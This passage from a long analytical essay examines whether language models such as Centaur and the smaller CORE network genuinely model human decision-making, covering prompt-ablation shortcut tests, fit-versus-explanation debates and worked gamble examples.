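When the tables are replaced by single numbers and the key is 1, the equation is close to the Rescorla-Wagner rule. In the slot-machine example, the memory holds 0.5, the input is 0.62 and the learning rate is 0.5. If nothing fades, the new value is 0.56, the same step as in that example. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the old value first fades to 0.45, and the new value is 0.535.

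On 597,873 held-out choices, CORE's NLL was 0.44 per choice and Centaur's was 0.65. CORE did better in 47 of the 62 studies. This is a strong result for such a small network, but the comparison favours CORE. CORE was trained on data from other participants in every one of these experiments, while Centaur was trained on the smaller Psych-101, which did not include some of them. Binz and Schulz also had AI models rewrite the transcripts, so even the experiments in Centaur's training data were worded differently. In addition, CORE can only predict a button press, whereas Centaur may assign some probability to other words. Centaur scored 0.44 on its own test participants, which suggests that these differences worsened its score considerably, although the mix of tasks was not the same. A fair comparison would require retraining Centaur on the same transcripts.

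The comparison with a Transformer, the standard design for language models, is fairer because Binz and Schulz trained one with a similar layout on the same transcripts. CORE beat it in all 62 studies, scoring 0.44 per choice against 0.55 (lower is better). The Transformer received pieces of words instead of speech sounds, but this can't explain much of the gap, because CORE's score worsened by only about 0.01 when it was given pieces of words too.

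Binz and Schulz also removed other components one at a time and retrained the network:

| Change to CORE | Rise in NLL per choice | Published effects reproduced (of 67) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 |
| One memory layer instead of six | 0.165 | 22 |
| No forgetting | 0.023 | 42 |
| Pieces of words instead of speech sounds | 0.012 | not reported |
| Storing the input itself instead of the prediction error | 0.007 | not reported |

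The stack of layers, which CORE shares with nearly every modern neural network, contributes by far the most to the score. Removing layers also removes most of the parameters, so the test can't separate the effect of hierarchy from the effect of size. Learning from prediction errors, the principle that most clearly comes from psychology, contributes the least.

### What does general text add?

The last column of that table comes from open-loop simulations. Binz and Schulz counted an effect as reproduced if it was statistically significant in the published direction, or not significant where the original study had predicted no effect. CORE was trained on these experiments, so its 50 successes show that it can learn human patterns and generate them by itself, but not that it could have predicted them in advance.

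The 17 failures are more useful for finding out what general text contributes. CORE did worst on language and social judgement, where it reproduced 7 of 12 effects, compared with 21 of 22 in exploration and reward learning. Three of those five failures were in interpreting existing compound words as people do, interpreting new ones, and spotting ungrammatical sentences better than chance. English speakers know that a snowman is made of snow and a milkman isn't made of milk, but that knowledge isn't in the record of a psychology experiment. The other two involve the wording of moral dilemmas and the effect of an inferior third product on what shoppers choose.

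Most of the failures were in other areas, though. CORE missed five effects in learning functions and categories, four in choices about risk or delay, two in planning and one in reward learning. In one task, it improved with practice but people didn't. Six of the 17 effects were in the right direction but not statistically significant, and Binz and Schulz found that some of these are fragile in people too. When they redrew samples from the original participants, the effects reappeared only 65% to 85% of the time, so even a perfect copy of the participants would have missed some of them.

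So missing world knowledge accounts for only part of the gap. To measure that part, researchers could test an untuned base model on the same 67 effects. If general text supplies what CORE lacks, the base model should succeed with compound words and grammar, even if it does worse than CORE at learning from rewards. Researchers could also check whether the 15 studies in which Centaur predicted better are mostly about language.

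General text probably matters more for new experiments than for familiar ones. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, which fine-tuned Qwen3 models on Psych-101, a tenfold increase in model size lowered NLL by only 0.014 for new participants in the same experiments, but by 0.104 for experiments outside the training set. The larger models may have kept more from their general text, which fine-tuning can replace only for the kinds of task it covers. CORE's test doesn't address this because Binz and Schulz held out sessions, not whole experiments.

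CORE learned from millions of human choices, and an untuned model gets no such training, so CORE is little help in explaining why an untuned model matches people. But it does show that a model can predict choices in familiar experiments very well without training on general text, so Centaur's success on such experiments needn't depend on what Llama had learned from the web.

### Do named components make an explanation?

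Binz and Schulz acknowledge that "CORE's principles are interpretable, but its computations are not." Its components have familiar names, such as memory, forgetting and prediction error. But while a learning rate in Rescorla and Wagner's theory is one number with a plain meaning, each layer of CORE has 128 learning rates. The network recalculates all of them at every speech sound, using weights that no one chose or can easily interpret.

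They did check whether the quantities behave as their names suggest. According to theories of learning, people should adjust less as evidence accumulates, and the clearest of the 128 learning rates in one layer fell in 15 of 17 experiments. Picking the clearest example makes the pattern look stronger than it is, but 89 of the 128 also fell on average, compared with about 64 expected by chance. In 94 of the 128 dimensions, the memory also faded faster at the boundary between two games than at the end of a game, in line with a theory that people start afresh when one event ends and another begins.

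This is some evidence that the psychological names are apt. But CORE's design also borrows from machine learning, where engineers developed very similar memory updates to process long texts efficiently. The equation is the same whichever field names its parts, so the psychological names alone don't make a model that fits well an explanation of how people decide. Removing a component shows that this network predicts better with it, but the component could help by making the network easier to train.

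In *Modeling the Integrated minD At Scale*, a research proposal for models of this kind, Binz suggests testing this by generating choices from artificial participants with known mechanisms and checking whether fitting the large model recovers them. For CORE, researchers could simulate people who store experiences without calculating prediction errors, then train both versions of the network on their choices. If the version with prediction errors still did better, its small advantage on human data would not be evidence that people learn from prediction errors.

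## Do the predictions rest on the task or on shortcuts in the text?

A good score doesn't show which parts of a transcript a model used. The prompt contains the instructions, what the participant saw, the payouts and the earlier choices, and a model could do fairly well with only the choices. Take this made-up session with two slot machines:

> You press F and win 62 points. You press F and win 58 points. You press F and win 31 points. You press J and win 55 points. You press J and win 60 points. You press J and win 52 points. You press J and win 57 points. You press J and win 63 points.

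Suppose a program ignores payouts and always gives a probability of 0.8 to a repeat of the previous press. It favours the machine the player chose on six of the seven presses after the first, and its NLL is 0.42, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A Rescorla-Wagner learner with the same settings as before ($\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 5$) uses the payouts and favours the chosen machine all seven times, even at the switch. But its NLL is worse, at 0.50, because its predictions are more cautious. With $\beta = 10$, its NLL would be 0.35, better than the repeat rule's. The repeat rule does well without using the payouts because players tend to stay with a machine that pays, so their previous choices partly reflect the payouts.

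Several critics suspect that Centaur predicts people in much the same way, which they call a shortcut. It is reasonable for a model to use earlier choices, because people do repeat themselves, and the learning model that Binz and colleagues fitted includes terms for repetition. But a model that used little else would predict wrongly as soon as the task changed and the person responded to the change.

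### Taking the task away

The obvious test is to delete parts of the prompt and score the model again. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, did this with Centaur in four experiments. In two, they left little more than the choices. One was a bandit task with thirty options, where neighbouring options give similar rewards. They deleted the purpose of the game, the description of the rewards and every payout. In the other, participants used several cues to judge a quantity on a nine-point scale. With the cues deleted, only a string of numbers remained. Centaur could still predict participants' responses better than cognitive models that had the whole task.

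Xie and Zhu also did the reverse, keeping the task and deleting the participant's earlier choices. Centaur then did worse than the cognitive models. But in a similar test by Binz and colleagues, on gambles and choices about money over time, Centaur still reached about half of the estimated noise ceiling without the earlier choices. It must have got that much from the options themselves, which counts against the most extreme version of the critics' claim.

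Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, chose the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and changed the prompts in three ways. They removed the instructions, kept only the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to output J at every choice. Both without instructions and with the order to output J, Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks, and it beat untuned Llama with the original prompt on two. With only the choices, Centaur beat the cognitive models on two tasks. It did significantly better with the original prompt than with any of the altered ones.

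Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. They expected a model that understood them to score around chance once they were removed. But the prompt without instructions still shows what the participant saw, chose and earned on every trial, and a human reader could work out most of the rules from it.

The false instruction is also a less decisive test than it seems. Centaur was trained to predict what the participant in a transcript does next. If the transcript begins with an instruction to press J and then shows the participant pressing other keys, the best prediction is that they will keep ignoring the instruction.

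Beating the cognitive model is also a low bar in the gardening task, where the published baseline does worse than guessing.

### Long lists of digits and solo play

Other critics looked for behaviour that no person would show. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, write that simple changes to an experiment, or absurd instructions, make Centaur behave in wildly implausible ways. In the *Science* news story *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, O'Grady (2025) reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in these tests, while people commonly manage about seven, and that with the right prompt it gave reaction times of one millisecond.

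Psych-101 includes a task in which people repeat lists of digits, and Centaur predicts their answers well, with an NLL of 0.55 compared with 0.94 for the cognitive model. The model seems to have learned where people make mistakes on lists of ordinary length, but not a limit that would also apply to longer lists. The digits stay in the prompt, where a language model can easily copy them. The reaction-time result is less telling because a reaction time is only a number in the text for Centaur. The result shows that a prompt can override what the model learned about human speed.

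The simulations by Namazova and colleagues also bear on the shortcut question, because when Centaur plays alone, the prompt still contains every payout but no longer reflects a person's habits. Their benchmark, an artificial Rescorla-Wagner learner, reacts quickly when the better machine turns bad. If its estimates are 0.8 and 0.2, two unrewarded presses in a row lower the first to 0.2, and the learner then has no preference between the machines. A strong habit of repeating choices would explain the runs in which Centaur never left the first machine, but not those in which it seemed to choose at random.

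### A wider removal test

Four experiments are too few to tell whether history is usually enough. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Nick Oh and Fernand Gobet repeated the removal test on 27 experiments, with eight Qwen3 and Llama models that they had fine-tuned on Psych-101. They stripped the prompts in three steps, and each step kept the earlier cuts:

1. They removed the instructions.
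2. They masked the content of the stimuli and payouts but kept the sentences, so that "get 85 points" became "get some points". They also added a short line naming the possible keys.
3. They removed those sentences too, which left the line about the keys and the participant's choices.

The second step distinguishes between two shortcuts. A model might predict from the choices alone, or it might also need the familiar layout of each trial but ignore what the sentences say. In the second case, masking should hardly worsen its predictions.

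Oh and Gobet measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{reduced prompt}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{whole prompt}}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of options. $R$ is 1 if the model loses nothing, 0 if it does only as well as guessing, and negative if it does worse. The average $R$ fell to 0.84 without instructions, −0.12 with masked content and −0.26 with only the choices. Masking accounts for 75.7% of the total drop from 1 to −0.26. The paper's abstract describes this less exactly, as masking destroying 75.7% of what the models had learned.

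Those averages overstate how much the models depend on content in most experiments. $R$ can't go much above 1 but has no lower limit, so a few very bad scores can lower the average a lot. With only the choices left, the eight models still did at least as well as guessing in 20 of the 27 experiments.

Oh and Gobet also published Centaur's own scores under the same conditions, which show that the effect is uneven. The first four tasks in the table are the ones Liu and Ding used. All scores are NLLs, so lower is better.

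| Experiment | Guessing | Cognitive model | Centaur, whole prompt | No instructions | Content masked | Choices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with thirty options | 3.40 | 2.76 | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.45 | 2.62 |
| Judgement from several cues | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Gardening | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Learning several reward tasks | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
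| Options with several attributes | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Columbia card task | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Iowa Gambling Task | 1.39 | 1.16 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Two-step task (one of three) | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 1.18 | 1.23 |

In the Columbia card task, players turn over one card after another until they stop or hit a losing card. They press the same key most of the time, and Centaur keeps about 83% of its advantage over guessing when it has only the choices. In the gardening task, where each decision depends on the tree on offer, it keeps almost nothing. (Even the whole-prompt score for that task is uncertain: Binz and colleagues reported 0.38, not 0.49.)

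These scores imply that, in a typical experiment, Centaur kept a little under half of its advantage with masked content and about a quarter with only the choices. These figures are medians, which a few extreme scores can't distort. Centaur's averages are about −0.2 for both, close to those for the smaller models. Neither version of the shortcut claim works as a general account, but the content of the trials matters less in a typical experiment than the 75.7% suggests.

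With masked content, Centaur scored 1.18 on the two-step task, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by guessing between two options. One likely reason is that masking sometimes hid which options were available. In one published example, "You can choose between option T and option L" became "You can choose between options". If a session uses several pairs of keys, the model then has to spread its probability over all of them. On the probabilistic instrumental learning task, Centaur's masked score was 2.07, close to the 2.08 it would get by guessing among eight keys.

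Part of the measured loss may therefore come from hiding which options were available, rather than from hiding the information a participant would have used to choose between them. Placeholders can also mislead a model that was not trained on them. In two experiments, the models predicted better with the trial text removed than with its content masked. A cleaner test would replace each payout or stimulus with a different realistic one and leave the options visible. If a model predicts from the payouts, its predictions should shift towards whichever machine now appears to pay better.

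### What survives of the shortcut claim?

A narrower version of the claim is better supported, that in some tasks Centaur's lead over the cognitive models may come from the participant's history. Of the 27 experiments in the wider test, 26 have a published cognitive model, and Centaur beats that model in eight of them when given only the choices. One of the eight is the gardening task, where guessing would also beat the model. The other seven are five learning tasks, including the Iowa Gambling Task, and two collections of gambles.

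In choices13k, one of those collections, each person answered the same problem five times. People often repeat their first choice, so a model can predict many later answers without reading the odds. Given only the choices, Centaur scored 0.56 (lower is better), compared with 0.66 for the cognitive model. It scored 0.43 with the whole prompt, so it also used the gambles. The cognitive model couldn't use the person's earlier answers. Researchers could add a term for repeating them and see how much of Centaur's lead remains.

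The instructions mattered little in most of these experiments. Centaur may still use them, but it had trained on many other people's sessions from the same experiments, so a sentence about a tree's leafiness could be enough to identify the gardening task without them. In the Iowa Gambling Task, though, removing the instructions raised Centaur's NLL from 0.91 to 1.08, worse than its score with the choices alone. Oh and Gobet suggest that trial text without its instructions can lead a model to mistake the task for a different one.

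### Shuffling the trials

A model might use the stimuli but ignore the order of the trials. Oh and Gobet tested this in two experiments by shuffling the earlier trials into 50 random orders and measuring how much each prediction varied.

In the odd-one-out task, the experimenters drew each set of three objects independently and gave no feedback, so the order of the trials carries no information. Shuffling the trials hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. This counts against the possibility that the models were just repeating the participant's last key press, because shuffling changes which key that was.

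The other experiment asked people to choose between money now and money later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Here, shuffling the order did change the predictions. Oh and Gobet think it should, because the procedure could never have produced the shuffled sessions.

That argument is open to doubt, because a shortcut such as repeating the person's last choice would also be sensitive to order in this task. Shuffling keeps every earlier offer next to its answer. If a person has a fixed degree of patience, as the standard formula assumes, those pairs contain the same information about it in any order, and an ideal forecast wouldn't change. Order should matter to an ideal forecast only if people's choices really depend on what came just before, for example because a small offer looks worse after a large one.

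Only the odd-one-out result clearly favours the models, and it comes from a single task. Most experiments in Psych-101 have real dependencies between trials, so this test would suit few other tasks.

### What carries over to untuned models?

Nearly all of these tests used Centaur or other models fine-tuned on Psych-101. In the shuffling test, Oh and Gobet also ran untuned base models, but they based their conclusions on the fine-tuned ones.

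One finding also applies to other models because it concerns the data. If people mostly press the same key in the Columbia card task, any model can use that pattern to predict their choices. An untuned base model may be especially likely to do so, since it was trained only to continue text, and text often contains repeated patterns. This would fit the results from games played over several rounds, where base models outperformed post-trained ones only after the first round.

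Findings about how much Centaur depends on each part of the prompt don't apply to untuned models. Fine-tuning taught Centaur how people respond to these particular stimuli and payouts, and perhaps to recognise each experiment from its wording. An untuned model hasn't had this training, so it may depend more on the instructions.

Still, the published scores allow a rough check on untuned Llama 70B. If it predicts choices much better from the whole prompt than Centaur does from the earlier choices alone, it is probably using more than those choices. In the task with options that have several attributes, untuned Llama scored 0.15 and Centaur 0.74, where lower is better. For judgements from several cues, the scores were 1.28 and 1.94. Untuned Llama must be getting most of its accuracy in these tasks from the stimuli.

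In the Iowa Gambling Task, by contrast, untuned Llama scored 0.99 with the whole prompt and Centaur scored 0.97 with only the choices. The result is similar for a bandit with four machines whose payouts drift over time (0.88 and 0.86). In these two tasks, untuned Llama could be predicting people entirely from their earlier choices. The check isn't exact, because Centaur never trained on prompts reduced to choices, and a model that had would probably predict better from them.

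Studies of one-off decisions that made other changes to untuned models' prompts had mixed results. When Schröder and colleagues changed the wording of moral scenarios, untuned Llama's answers changed too, but not by enough. In Pilli and Nallur's study, GPT-4.1 hardly used what participants had said in conversation.

Researchers could run Oh and Gobet's test on untuned models with little extra work, because the code that strips the prompts is public and the base models are free to download. The comparison would be most useful on reward-learning tasks, where a person's past choices reveal so much about the payouts that even a model that ignores the payouts can appear to learn from them.

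## Does a good match explain why people choose as they do, or why the model works?

A good match between a model's predictions and people's choices doesn't explain what people noticed, remembered and weighed up before choosing. It also doesn't explain what the model calculated, or from which parts of the transcript. Understanding how a model predicts choices doesn't show how they were made, or vice versa. It's obvious how the repeat rule for slot machines makes its predictions, but the rule is wrong about the players, who respond to the payouts. Namazova and colleagues wrote the artificial learner in their reversal task, so they knew exactly how it chose, but they couldn't work out from that how Centaur predicted its choices.

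### Different rules, identical choices

Suppose two hypothetical people, A and B, are choosing between gambles. A values money in proportion to its square root and weights each outcome by its actual probability. B values money in proportion to the amount but is pessimistic. If the better outcome of a gamble has probability $p$, B gives it a weight of $p^2$ and gives the rest of the weight to the worse outcome.

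Offer each of them a gamble that pays $x$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. A's average satisfaction is $p\sqrt{x}$, the same as A would get from a certain payment of

$$\left(p\sqrt{x}\right)^2 = p^2 x$$

B values the gamble at

$$p^2 \cdot x + (1-p^2)\cdot 0 = p^2 x$$

Under both rules, an even chance of \$100 is therefore worth \$25. If both turn cash values into choice probabilities with the same softmax, they give the same probability to every choice among such gambles, so their NLLs are identical. Neither ten million more of these choices nor tests on new participants would distinguish them.

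A gamble with two prizes does distinguish A from B. For an even chance of \$100 or \$36, A averages the square roots, 10 and 6, to get 8, which corresponds to \$64 in cash. B adds a quarter of \$100 to three quarters of \$36 and gets \$52. If the alternative is a sure \$58, A prefers the gamble and B prefers the cash. If their choices are noisy, with a softmax $\beta$ of 0.1 per dollar, A gambles 65% of the time and B 35%. Twenty answers to this question would then typically favour the right rule by a factor of about thirty.

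A is cautious because each extra dollar matters less to A than the last, while B is cautious because of how B treats the odds. This difference also matters outside the laboratory, since a clearer display of the odds might change B's choices but shouldn't change A's.

Suppose a language model perfectly predicts people's choices among the single-prize gambles. This doesn't show whether people are like A or like B, or which rule, if either, the network's own calculations resemble. Asking the model about the gamble on \$100 or \$36 would help show how it extends the pattern, but would show nothing about people until they answered the same question.

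Real collections are less extreme than this because they contain many kinds of gamble, which rules out many ways of choosing. But the trials on which two theories predict different choices may be a small part of the data, and an average score over all trials can hide the results on those few.

### What a good fit leaves out

Psychologists were debating what a good fit shows long before language models existed. In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler (2000) object to treating a close fit as support for a theory with free parameters, which are numbers that researchers adjust to suit the data. They argue that a reader also needs to know how flexible the theory is, how firmly the data rule out the results the theory forbids, and how likely other results were.

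Suppose 65% of participants accept a gamble. One theory allows any share between 60% and 70%, and another allows any share. Both fit the result, but only the first could have failed. The result still gives the first theory little support if the study had 25 participants, because the share in a sample that small is typically off by about ten percentage points. It also gives little support if nobody would have expected a share below 60% or above 70%.

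Testing on held-out participants answers part of this objection. A model so flexible that it just fits the noise in its training data will predict new people badly, and Centaur predicts them well. But the new people did the same experiments as the people in the training data. The test can't show whether fine-tuning would have fitted completely different behaviour just as well, and it probably would have.

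Nobody has adjusted an untuned model to participants' choices, so its predictions can clearly fail if researchers fix the prompt and the scoring in advance. Untuned Llama, for example, scored worse than guessing on choices between gambles. In that respect, a match by an untuned model is more impressive than a match by Centaur.

Llama's success supports the claim that text carries information about human choice, but it doesn't favour one account of how people choose over another. A successful risky prediction supports a theory because the prediction follows from the theory. Llama's predictions follow from its training text and weights, and nobody has derived them from a claim about how people decide. If people chose differently, they would also write differently, and the same training would presumably lead to different predictions.

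### A model without a theory

Bowers and colleagues complain that nobody has subjected Centaur to severe tests. A severe test of a claim is one that the claim would probably fail if it were false. Bowers had already argued for such tests in 2023, for networks that recognise objects in pictures about as well as people do. According to *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition* (2026), a post on the Error Statistics blog, many researchers suppose that these networks learn to recognise objects much as people do, but Bowers and colleagues consider the evidence for that remarkably weak.

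The objection applies to average scores on Psych-101. Almost any sensible model would get many of the trials right, so the average is a fairly weak test of any particular claim about the mind. The objection applies less to the simulations that Binz and colleagues ran, which could have failed, and partly did when Namazova and colleagues looked at other statistics.

Bowers and colleagues also argue that even if Centaur responded to every manipulation as a person would, it's unclear what psychologists would have learned. They are right about the model as it stands, because nobody can tell from its 70 billion weights whether people refuse a bet because they dislike losses or because they look mainly at the worst outcome. But researchers might eventually learn this with the model's help.

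O'Grady reports Bowers's comparison with an analogue clock and a digital clock, which agree on the time but work in very different ways. Agreement alone doesn't prove whether two clocks work alike, since many clocks with hands keep time with a quartz crystal, just as digital ones do. To show that Centaur works differently from people, Bowers needs separate evidence, such as its recall of 256 digits. That difference in memory matters in any task that strains memory, but it matters less when someone chooses between \$58 and a gamble described in one line.

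In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) focus on mechanisms, the parts and steps that produce behaviour. They argue that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". They compare it with cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar, programs with fixed components for memory and learning, from which researchers build models of many different tasks. They write that any serious theory of this kind rules out some behaviour, such as memories of events becoming easier to retrieve as time passes, or people recalling long lists better than short ones. They argue that Centaur could reproduce both, and probably any other data with some regularity in them, including data that didn't come from people.

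That argument counts against the training method but not against the trained model. Fine-tuning could probably fit Llama to almost any consistent pattern, but the trained model has fixed weights and assigns much higher probability to some behaviour than to other behaviour. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicts people better than it predicts an artificial player, but they tested only the finished model, so this doesn't answer Orr and colleagues. We could test their argument directly by fine-tuning another copy of Llama on artificial participants whose memories improve with time. If that copy learned as easily as Centaur did, the method would have no built-in assumptions about human memory, and its success couldn't support any theory of it.

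One of Orr and colleagues' supporting arguments is weaker. They count about 7,000 parameters for every choice in the training data, but that includes Llama's own weights, which fine-tuning left unchanged. Fine-tuning adjusted about 105 million parameters, or ten per choice. That total is still far larger than the handful in a cognitive model, but it suggests Centaur was much less free to adapt to the data than the 7,000 figure implies.

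### From behaving like people to working like them

Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like performance. Someone sees a program give the same answers as people, assumes it uses the same process, and then explains the program with the theory that explains people. For example, if a language model turns down an even chance of winning \$110 or losing \$100, "loss averse" is a fair description of its answer. But the refusal alone doesn't support the further claim that the model refused *because* losses weigh more heavily than gains in its calculations.

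They give three reasons why this mistake is easy to make with Centaur. One is that Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to match human choices, so it isn't surprising that it does. This reason doesn't apply to untuned models, whose developers weren't trying to match human choices. Their match needs more explanation, although the fact that people wrote their training text may be enough to explain it.

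Another reason is that many different processes can produce the same behaviour, as with choosers A and B. This applies to all language models, tuned or not, and to cognitive models. Da Pelo and colleagues intended their test on the two-step task to illustrate this point.

The remaining reason comes from brain scans. Binz and colleagues used scans from an earlier study in which 94 people each made 300 choices in the two-step task. They trained a regression to predict the activity in each brain region from the network's internal activations at the same point in the session. Centaur's activations predicted the scans better than untuned Llama's did, and much better than the quantities in a conventional cognitive model. In a second test on five people reading sentences, fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007, which was barely significant (p = 0.045).

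Predicting brain activity better after fine-tuning doesn't show that the network became more like a brain. Suppose some region becomes active whenever a reward arrives. Any program that registers rewards contains a number that will help to predict that region's activity, even if the program only counts rewards and never uses them to choose. The comparison with the cognitive model is also lopsided, because the regression has far more numbers to use from a large network.

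The comparison with Llama doesn't have that problem, since the two networks are practically the same size. It suggests that the network contains information also present in the brain, and that training on choices made this information easier to extract. The correlation doesn't show what the information is or whether the brain and the network use it in the same way. Da Pelo and colleagues also report that models without this fine-tuning can agree closely with brain scans.

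Da Pelo and colleagues prefer models that resemble the mind in structure, and they compare today's systems with aeroplanes, which fly by different means from birds. But the same physics explains how a plane's wing and a gliding bird's wing produce lift, so a plane can help explain a bird's lift, though not its flapping. Da Pelo and colleagues also accept that no model can copy its target in every respect, so researchers have to choose a level of description and demand a match there. For gambles, the relevant level might be the procedure a person uses, such as multiplying payoffs by probabilities or just comparing the worst outcomes. A network without neurons could match people at that level.

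### Predicting a choice, giving reasons and explaining it

A language model can also give reasons for the choices it predicts, which makes it especially easy to mistake prediction for explanation. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) separates the claims that a model predicts what people choose, that it gives plausible reasons for those choices, and that those reasons reflect what actually produced the choices. Accuracy on new choices supports the first claim, and readers' judgements that the reasons are coherent support the second. Even together, they don't establish an explanation, because a model could predict the choice first and then make up persuasive reasons for it.

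Wang uses loss aversion as an example, illustrated here with made-up numbers. A person with \$100 turns down an even chance of winning \$110 or losing \$100. A model predicts the refusal and writes that the person disliked the possible loss. In a second version, which contains no loss, the person starts with nothing and chooses between a certain \$100 and an even chance of \$210 or nothing. The possible final amounts are the same in both versions. The table shows what three kinds of chooser would do.

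| Chooser | Has \$100: even chance of winning \$110 or losing \$100 | Has nothing: certain \$100, or even chance of \$210 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows expected value | Accepts the bet | Gambles |
| Counts losses 2.25 times as much as gains | Refuses the bet | Gambles |
| Values the final amount by its square root | Refuses the bet | Takes the \$100 |

The refusal rules out only the chooser who follows expected value. Dislike of losses explains the refusal for only one of the two remaining choosers, but the explanation sounds equally convincing for both. Only the answer to the second question shows which of them the person resembles.

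Wang's standard for an explanation follows the same logic. Researchers should say which feature of the decision the explanation covers, such as sensitivity to losses or attention to one outcome, and use tests that suit that feature. They should show that the explanation does better than weaker rivals, such as those from a program that writes its reasons after being told the choice or one that repeats textbook phrases. They should also limit their claims to the tasks and people they tested.

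Wang notes that a model's written reasoning may not be what led to its prediction. Even if it is, it describes only how the model made the prediction, and the person may have decided in another way.

One test Wang recommends is whether a model's account recovers a mechanism that researchers already know. Zhu, Xie and colleagues came close to this when they trained their model on choices generated by an expected-value rule, and the model's written reasons changed to fit. This is modest evidence in the model's favour, but reasoning models tend to follow expected value anyway. A chooser like B, who squares probabilities, would be a much harder test.

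People may not be reliable about their own reasons either. Wang cites work in which people gave convincing reasons for choices after the experimenters had secretly switched the outcomes. Wang takes this as a reason to be careful with both kinds of report, which seems right. The same standard applies to psychologists' formulas. If prospect theory fits a set of choices well, that is first of all evidence that it can predict them. Its advantage is that anyone can use the formulas to work out what should happen in a new case, and so design a question that could prove the theory wrong.

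### The case for starting with prediction

Binz and colleagues call a model that predicts behaviour in many settings a first step towards a unified theory of cognition, and they describe translating Centaur into such a theory as the next step. They don't equate prediction with explanation. According to Orr and colleagues, the earlier preprint made a stronger claim, which was toned down for publication. Binz's institute, Helmholtz Munich, is less careful in its publicity. *AI That Thinks Like Us* presents Centaur as combining transparent explanation with reliable prediction, but the published study shows only the prediction.

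Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, argue that psychology's near-total focus on causes has left it with intricate theories that have little or unknown ability to predict behaviour. A theory that can't predict what people do is doubtful, however sensible its mechanism sounds. *The Integration of Explanation and Prediction in Behavioral Science* (2026) adds that experiments on causes often establish that a factor has some effect without showing how large it is or how it combines with others. Predictive models learn how factors combine, but these patterns may not be causal and may fail when conditions change.

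A model built for prediction can mislead people about causes. Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, points out that modellers often bias such models on purpose to stop them from fitting noise. For example, if income and education both affect a choice and nearly always go together, a predictive model can ignore education and lose almost no accuracy. Anyone who read the model as a list of causes would wrongly conclude that education doesn't matter.

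So the "first step" argument is sound if it means that a theory of choice must eventually predict at least as well as the best black box, but not if it means that a predictor becomes a theory as it gets more accurate, because even a perfect predictor wouldn't distinguish A from B on single-prize gambles.

Frank and Goodman make a different case in *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence*, pointing out that current AI models are "stimulus-computable", meaning they can work from much the same material that people see or read, which most cognitive models can't do. Prospect theory, for example, needs someone to supply the payoffs and probabilities as numbers, so it can't explain how a reader gets from a paragraph about an investment to a judgement of its risk. A model that starts from the paragraph has to perform that step somehow.

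This argument applies fully to Marantz and Plonsky's study, because people and models read the same descriptions of lotteries. It applies much less to tasks in which participants reacted to pictures under time pressure, because the model gets a written description of what people saw. Orr and colleagues point out that Binz and colleagues never gave the text versions to human participants, so nobody knows how people would respond to the text Centaur was shown.

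Frank and Goodman see the most exciting opportunity in AI models that learn from about as much data as a person does and that researchers then test with careful experiments. Untuned commercial models learn from far more data than that. A person reading 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would read about seven billion words in eighty years, while developers train large language models on trillions. Centaur is no closer, because it also learned from ten million human choices, and no participant learned to choose that way. Frank and Goodman's argument therefore supports small models with controlled training data, such as Arithmetic-GPT, better than it supports the models that currently predict people best.

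### Like people in the choice, unlike them in the weighing

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested whether a match in choices extends to the process behind them. They started from a theory of human choice by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues. According to this theory, people use the context to decide what kind of problem they are facing, and the answer determines what they pay attention to. In an organic farm shop, jam feels like a treat, so quality matters more and price less. In a convenience store it is a staple, and the reverse holds. The value of an option with quality $q$ and price $p$ is

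$$u = \alpha_Q\, q - \alpha_P\, p$$

where the context sets the weights $\alpha_Q$ and $\alpha_P$.

Sun and colleagues had 12 post-trained models answer about 140,000 questions. In each question, the model saw a cue that suggested either a treat or a practical purchase, then chose between a standard and a premium version of a product such as a chef's knife. The five kinds of cue included having just earned a small reward and shopping on a specialist page instead of one sorted by price.

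Every model chose the premium version more often after the treat cues, which more than doubled the rate on average. Consumer research reports an effect in the same direction for people, so the models would have looked human if the test had stopped there.

But a cue could raise that rate in more than one way. Suppose the premium jar costs \$4 more and is 20 points better on a quality scale, with weights of 1 for price and 0.15 for quality. Its net advantage is 3 − 4 = −1, which favors the standard jar. If the treat cue changes the weights to 0.8 for price and 0.25 for quality, the advantage becomes 5 − 3.2 = 1.8. A cue that left the weights unchanged but added a bonus of 2.8 to any premium product would also give 1.8. A price change would distinguish the two explanations. If the premium jar costs another dollar, its advantage falls by 0.8 under the new weights and by 1 with the bonus.

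To test which account fits, the researchers varied the price and quality of the premium option and measured whether the cue changed the models' sensitivity to each. The theory predicts that a treat cue makes them less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. The analysis covers ten models and five cues, or 50 combinations. It excludes GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash because the probabilities behind their answers weren't available.

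| Effect of the treat cue on sensitivity | Share of combinations | Expected if each direction were a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Lower for price and higher for quality, as predicted | 26% | 25% |
| As predicted for only one of the two | 62% | 50% |
| The opposite for both | 12% | 25% |

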